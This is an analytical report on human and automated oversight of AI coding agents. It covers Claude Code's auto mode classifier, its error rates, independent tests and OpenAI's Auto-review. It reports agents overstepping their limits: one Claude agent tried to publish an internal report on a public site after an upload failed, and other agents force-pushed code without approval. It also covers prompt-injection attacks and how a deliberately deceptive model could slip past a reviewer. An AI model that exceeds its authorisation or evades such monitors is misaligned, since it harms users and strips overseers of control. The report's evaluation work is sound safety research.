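In the United States, debate has centred on a consultation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets widely used technical standards. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked how to develop and deploy agents securely. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) report more than 80 substantive replies, many from technology companies and trade associations. Several companies argued that human oversight should increase with an agent's autonomy and the stakes. Docusign, which sells software for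 signing contracts, gave the example of an agent that commits a company to a $1 million renewal without a checkpoint.

Microsoft argued in its reply that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, and gave a feature of its Copilot Studio as an example. A company can decide in advance which actions have a high impact, for instance by requiring approval for any payment, but uncertainty depends on the situation and has to be judged while the agent works. The two checks need to operate separately, because an agent can be confident about a payment that would do serious harm.

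In a related argument, Anthropic wrote in its study of agent use that a rule requiring approval of every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. Its filing to NIST describes other controls, including plan review, configurable tool permissions and models that pause before high-impact actions. Both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity warned NIST about approval fatigue.

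*The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, agrees, arguing that existing governance frameworks assume a person at every decision point. Other work complicates the argument, though it doesn't respond to Anthropic directly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* accepts that approval prompts work badly but argues for better ones, because only the user knows what the user wants. Yan's participants also blocked the most overreach when they had to approve everything, though this was over just 18 actions.

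Anthropic's data on experienced users show how people prefer to work, which is weak evidence about what keeps them safe. Its later experiment with planted commands is stronger evidence against requiring approval for every action in long coding sessions. Neither is much evidence about a narrower requirement to approve only serious actions. If about 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, a person would have to approve roughly 16 in every 2,000, about as many as Yan's participants handled in one sitting.

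The wording of official guidance matters even when the guidance is voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to treat a NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to adopt it. Advice that users approve every action could then become a requirement in practice, and companies might keep the approval prompts mainly as legal protection. At the conference where Yue's case came up, the researcher Kate Crawford warned of "accountability laundering", in which companies blame the algorithm when something goes wrong. With a log of hurried approvals, companies could blame the user instead.

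An inspector can easily confirm that a company's software stops before a payment, but Anthropic's preferred test, whether someone is in a position to monitor and intervene effectively, is much harder to verify. The inspector would need evidence such as how often reviewers catch planted errors, how quickly they can stop a run and whether the access limits hold under testing.

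## Letting a model review actions and pass on the rest

Access limits determine what an agent can reach, but whether an action within those limits is acceptable often depends on what the user wanted. Deleting a branch, a separate line of work in a code project, may be routine in one session and a serious loss in another. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a second model that reviews such actions in the user's place and passes only certain cases to the user. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example, because Anthropic has published its design and error rates and outside researchers have tested it.

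### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach this second model, the classifier. According to Anthropic, the harness first applies the user's permission rules. It then allows most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes elsewhere on the disk generally go to the classifier, as do edits to some sensitive files, such as those that configure the agent.

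Anthropic's auto mode lets project edits through because the user can review and reverse them later. But it suspends any rule that allows all Python or all shell commands, since those commands could do the most damage if they bypassed the classifier. Auto mode is therefore stricter than manual approval for users who have written such a rule.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. On a sample of ordinary tool calls, the first check flagged 8.5% of the calls, and only 0.4% of the sample was still blocked after the second.

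The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and the results so that malicious text in a web page or file can't influence the decision. A separate check scans the results for such text and warns the agent. But this leaves the classifier without context. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

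When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic says auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

Auto mode pauses and permission prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Users can't change either limit. Approving the action in the prompt turns auto mode back on. A person is therefore brought in when the agent is blocked repeatedly, not when a single action is unusually serious or the classifier is unsure. A dangerous action that the classifier wrongly allows doesn't count toward either limit.

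When auto mode launched in March, a run with no user present ended if it reached a limit. Now the agent keeps working, although the blocked actions still don't go ahead. This means a few false alarms no longer end an overnight job. But Anthropic had described the limit as a backstop against an agent that repeatedly pushes toward something the user wouldn't want, and an unattended agent can now keep trying.

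### What the error rates mean for a long session

Anthropic published three error rates for the classifier in March 2026. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, which the company treats as the false-alarm rate. It missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, or about nine, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions in a session, and that the first two rates apply to every action independently. The average results depend on how many of the actions are dangerous:

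| Share of actions that are dangerous | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked | Chance that at least one dangerous action runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 8 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 8 | 29% |
| 1 in 100 | 16.6 | 3.4 | 8 | 97% |

The false alarms are a minor problem. After each one, the agent normally tries again without interrupting the user, and at this rate false alarms alone would reach the 20-block limit only after about 5,000 actions. The misses are a bigger concern. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, nearly three sessions in ten would include a dangerous action that the classifier allowed.

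The 17% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, nine of which the classifier missed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, which would put the chance in the middle row between about 17% and 45%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed. Such overreach may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

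Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared copy. The request is related to the action but doesn't clearly authorise it. Anthropic says it has tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

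Asking the user would be worthwhile only with a much better signal of doubt than disagreement between the two checks. The first check alone missed only 6.6% of the overreach, so the second was wrongly clearing some dangerous actions that the first had flagged. The user, who alone knows what they meant, could catch some of these. But in a 2,000-action session with two dangerous actions, the user would have to answer about 162 requests, and on average only 0.2 of them would be dangerous. That is about one in 780, hardly better than the one in 1,000 among all actions. A person who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, would answer about 5,700 of these requests for each dangerous action caught.

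The number of blocks in ordinary use is a poor measure of how much danger the classifier stops. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions would have a 10% chance of a block even if every action were harmless.

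### The August results

In Anthropic's August comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. All the sessions came from accounts that had allowed the company to use their data.

Even a large gap among flagged sessions could disappear or reverse among all sessions. Suppose that 100,000 sessions ran in each mode, and that Anthropic's safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 3,000 of the auto mode ones. The published percentages would then mean 63 seriously harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 in auto mode. The real numbers may favour auto mode even more strongly than the percentages do, but readers can't tell because Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

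The comparison also leaves out bypass mode. Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise use bypass mode, so they are the most likely to benefit. The company acknowledged in March that auto mode was arguably a step backward for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier in a two-week pilot by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo retested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. In the unseen set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

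The 7% therefore includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. If the miss rate on the unseen set also started at 12%, the reported changes would bring it to about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic says the 7% shouldn't be read as a miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. It doesn't say whether the stronger classifier also blocks more harmless actions.

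Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text to redirect an agent that reads it. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only about 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so the test is much better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness.

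Anthropic paid for or ran all of this work, and it benefits if customers let agents run longer. It reports that auto mode users at business customers complete about 25% more pull requests, though keener users may be more likely to choose auto mode. According to Willison, Anthropic employee Cat Wu had said before the results came out that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later that August, security researcher Rehberger published an attack on auto mode. The attack succeeded in 60 to 80% of a handful of runs. These few successes show that the earlier tests hadn't covered everything, but not how common such attacks are.

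### What independent tests found

The first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), focused on unclear permission, the main source of misses in Anthropic's own data. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests for work on software infrastructure. Each request had a clear goal but left open how far the agent could go or how much risk it could take. The researchers then judged each of the 253 actions that changed something.

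Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Of all the actions, 36.8% were edits inside the project that never reached the classifier. Even among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and stopped 31.9% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, which are far less common in an ordinary session. They ran the test in April, soon after auto mode launched, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Still, the result indicates that the error rate depends heavily on how clearly the user states the request. Someone who gives short, vague instructions and relies on auto mode to work out their limits will get less protection than the published averages suggest.

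In another test, reported in *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used commands whose effects aren't visible in their text. They compared auto mode with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace before deciding whether to allow it. A reviewing model receives a short report of what the command changed, what protected files it read and what connections it attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

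The researchers used SABER, 682 tasks in which carrying out a normal request carelessly causes harm, and 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Each hidden-harm task had a harmless twin with the same request and command.

| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
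| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode prevented some harm, but much less than Caper. These aren't the rates a Claude Code customer would see, because Wu and colleagues used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier. They also ran each task only once, tested their own system against rivals, and ran the no-approval version in different software from auto mode. The comparison between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code is more reliable because only the approval method changed.

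A reviewer that can't see what a command does can prevent harm only by blocking nearly everything. In the most informative experiment, Caper's reviewer no longer received the report of a command's effects. It then blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, up from 1.0%, and still let more harm through than before.

Seeing the effects is less useful if the agent has to judge its own work. Wu and colleagues also tested Zhong and colleagues' file system, which shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo the changes. Harm remained in 35.3% of the hidden-harm tasks, though in normal use a person would also review the changes before accepting them. Caper can't reverse an email or a change to a remote system, so it cuts off the network during the trial run. A harmful program might also behave differently the second time it runs.

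The third test measured how much an automated reviewer would allow beyond what a task needed. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ajar* that this matters even if the agent never tries the extra actions, because a later attack might make it do so. They tested auto mode and four research systems on thousands of actions that weren't needed for a set of 97 office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. Their score gives an unnecessary look at a file a weight of 1 and an irreversible payment a weight of 27. The overall score ranges from 0 for a system that blocks everything to 1 for a system that allows everything.

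Auto mode scored 0.30, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 for the research systems using the same model. A list of permitted tools, with no limits on how the agent used them, scored 0.36. Auto mode would have allowed every action needed for 74 of 581 attacks, or 13%, while the research systems would have allowed 3% to 8%.

Auto mode was much more convenient. It refused only 1 to 3% of the legitimate actions in a shared sample, while the others refused 5 to 32%. Turning it on reduced the share of tasks completed by 3.4 percentage points, while one of the research systems reduced it by 35 points. But another, Progent, was stricter than auto mode and didn't reduce the share at all, so stricter limits don't always keep tasks from being completed.

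Sharma and colleagues could score auto mode only on actions that its agent proposed, and they presented each action without the earlier steps that the classifier would normally have as context. Sharma also helped build one of the rival systems, although that system lost the most completed tasks. Auto mode aims to block dangerous actions, not every unnecessary one, so its design partly explains a higher score. These points do less to excuse the 13% figure.

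### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. It reviews only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so an agent stops for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval, according to Trębacz and colleagues. They argue the reviewer should be separate from the agent because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval gate as one more obstacle.

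The two systems differ in several ways, as OpenAI's figures and its documentation show:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What mostly skips review | Reading, and edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox already allows |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its calls |
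| Blocks that stop the agent | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The last two rows don't show which system is more accurate, because the companies used different tests. OpenAI's false-alarm figure is also accurate only if users were right to approve those requests. If a user approved a dangerous request without reading it, the test would count the reviewer's correct refusal as a mistake.

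Auto-review has more context because it reads the results of the agent's calls, but malicious text in those results can reach it too. It caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories, and 90.2% once OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. In the test Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% in Full Access mode. OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results.

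The sandbox gives Codex some protection that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, since an unreviewed command can't normally use the network or edit files outside the workspace. Inside the workspace, however, Codex can do damage without any review. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests happened inside the workspace, so the requests would never have reached it. Claude Code users can also turn on a sandbox alongside auto mode, which limits the damage when the classifier makes a mistake.

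OpenAI warns that its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer and that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. OpenAI also doesn't expect Auto-review to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or stay inside the sandbox.

### How automated review became the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for one business plan. It became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July, but they had to turn it on. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its individual and small-team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch.

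Large organisations and customers using Claude through other cloud providers had more time to prepare. In August, Anthropic said it planned to change their default to auto mode within about a month. With version 2.1.283, it made auto mode the starting mode on every plan and provider for people working in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The change came between 26 August and 12 November, when Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked versions 2.1.246 and 2.1.322.

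On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again starting with individual and team plans. People who don't write software use these apps, but Anthropic's safety data came from Claude Code. An assistant that handles someone's email and travel has no project folder to restore and no colleague reviewing a pull request. The banking and office tasks that Sharma and colleagues used are closer to this work, and auto mode allowed more than its rivals on those tasks.

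Some sessions still start with manual approval, including those in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. Scripted runs also start this way unless the user chooses otherwise, and since nobody is there to approve actions, the harness refuses any that the user hasn't approved in advance. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for everyone.

### What people still decide

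In auto mode, approving a plan may be the user's last decision until the work is finished, but nobody has shown that users notice dangerous steps in the plans they approve.

By default, the classifier blocks high-stakes infrastructure actions, such as releasing software to live systems, deleting large amounts of cloud storage and changing who has access. A user can clear many of these blocks by typing an approval, but according to Anthropic, the user must name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" isn't enough because it leaves out the branch. Each approval normally covers one action, and some blocks, such as those on sending secrets outside the organisation, stay in place whatever the user says.

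Typing a branch name takes more thought than clicking "yes", and users have to do it only for a few serious actions. This makes it a sensible way to slow them down, although nobody has tested whether it makes them more careful. Users can also approve a blocked action from a list of recent blocks, which may be easier to do without thinking.

The harness handles the deletion of a whole home directory or similarly important folder separately. In a terminal, it refuses the deletion if the user doesn't respond within two minutes. Yan's proposed countdown would let a reversible action go ahead unless the user cancelled it, but refusing is safer for a deletion this serious when nobody answers.

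Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block matching actions even if its default rules allow them. But the classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost in compaction, much as Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent was, while a permission rule can't. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and a rule that always requires approval for such commands is more dependable than remembering to watch for them.

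The classifier blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved, and from approving its own. But it allows the agent to push code straight to the project's main branch, which can have the same effect as a merge. In March, Anthropic listed such direct pushes among the actions its default rules blocked. Many projects have their own settings that prevent them, and these still apply. In a project without such settings, code could reach the main branch without anyone having looked at it.

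A model is a poor substitute for the person who approves a merge. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of finished code, half of them incorrect. The lenient models accepted 77 to 95% of the incorrect code, and the strict ones rejected 41 to 58% of the correct code. Given a correct and an incorrect version of the same work, the models accepted the correct one and rejected the incorrect one in only 4 to 19% of cases.

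People aren't reliable at this either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed only 39% of silent defects. The tasks differed, so the figures can't show whether people or models are better. A model can still help by pointing out problems before a person decides. OpenAI has a model review every internal pull request. The company accepts somewhat more missed problems in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many.

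Repeated blocks are a weaker reason to call someone. In the session with one dangerous action in 1,000, about five blocks in six would be false alarms. Consecutive blocks may be more serious than average, but if most are still false alarms, users will learn to approve these prompts as well. Calling a person gets a stuck agent moving again, which may be its main practical benefit.

Auto mode doesn't consult users often enough when a request is unclear. Most of the classifier's mistakes are about what the user agreed to, and it did worst in tests on ambiguous requests, yet auto mode discourages the agent from asking. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the agent could settle with one question whether that includes the shared copies, which the classifier may infer wrongly. The agent would need to ask before it started deleting, and only when the answer could change what it was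 allowed to do.
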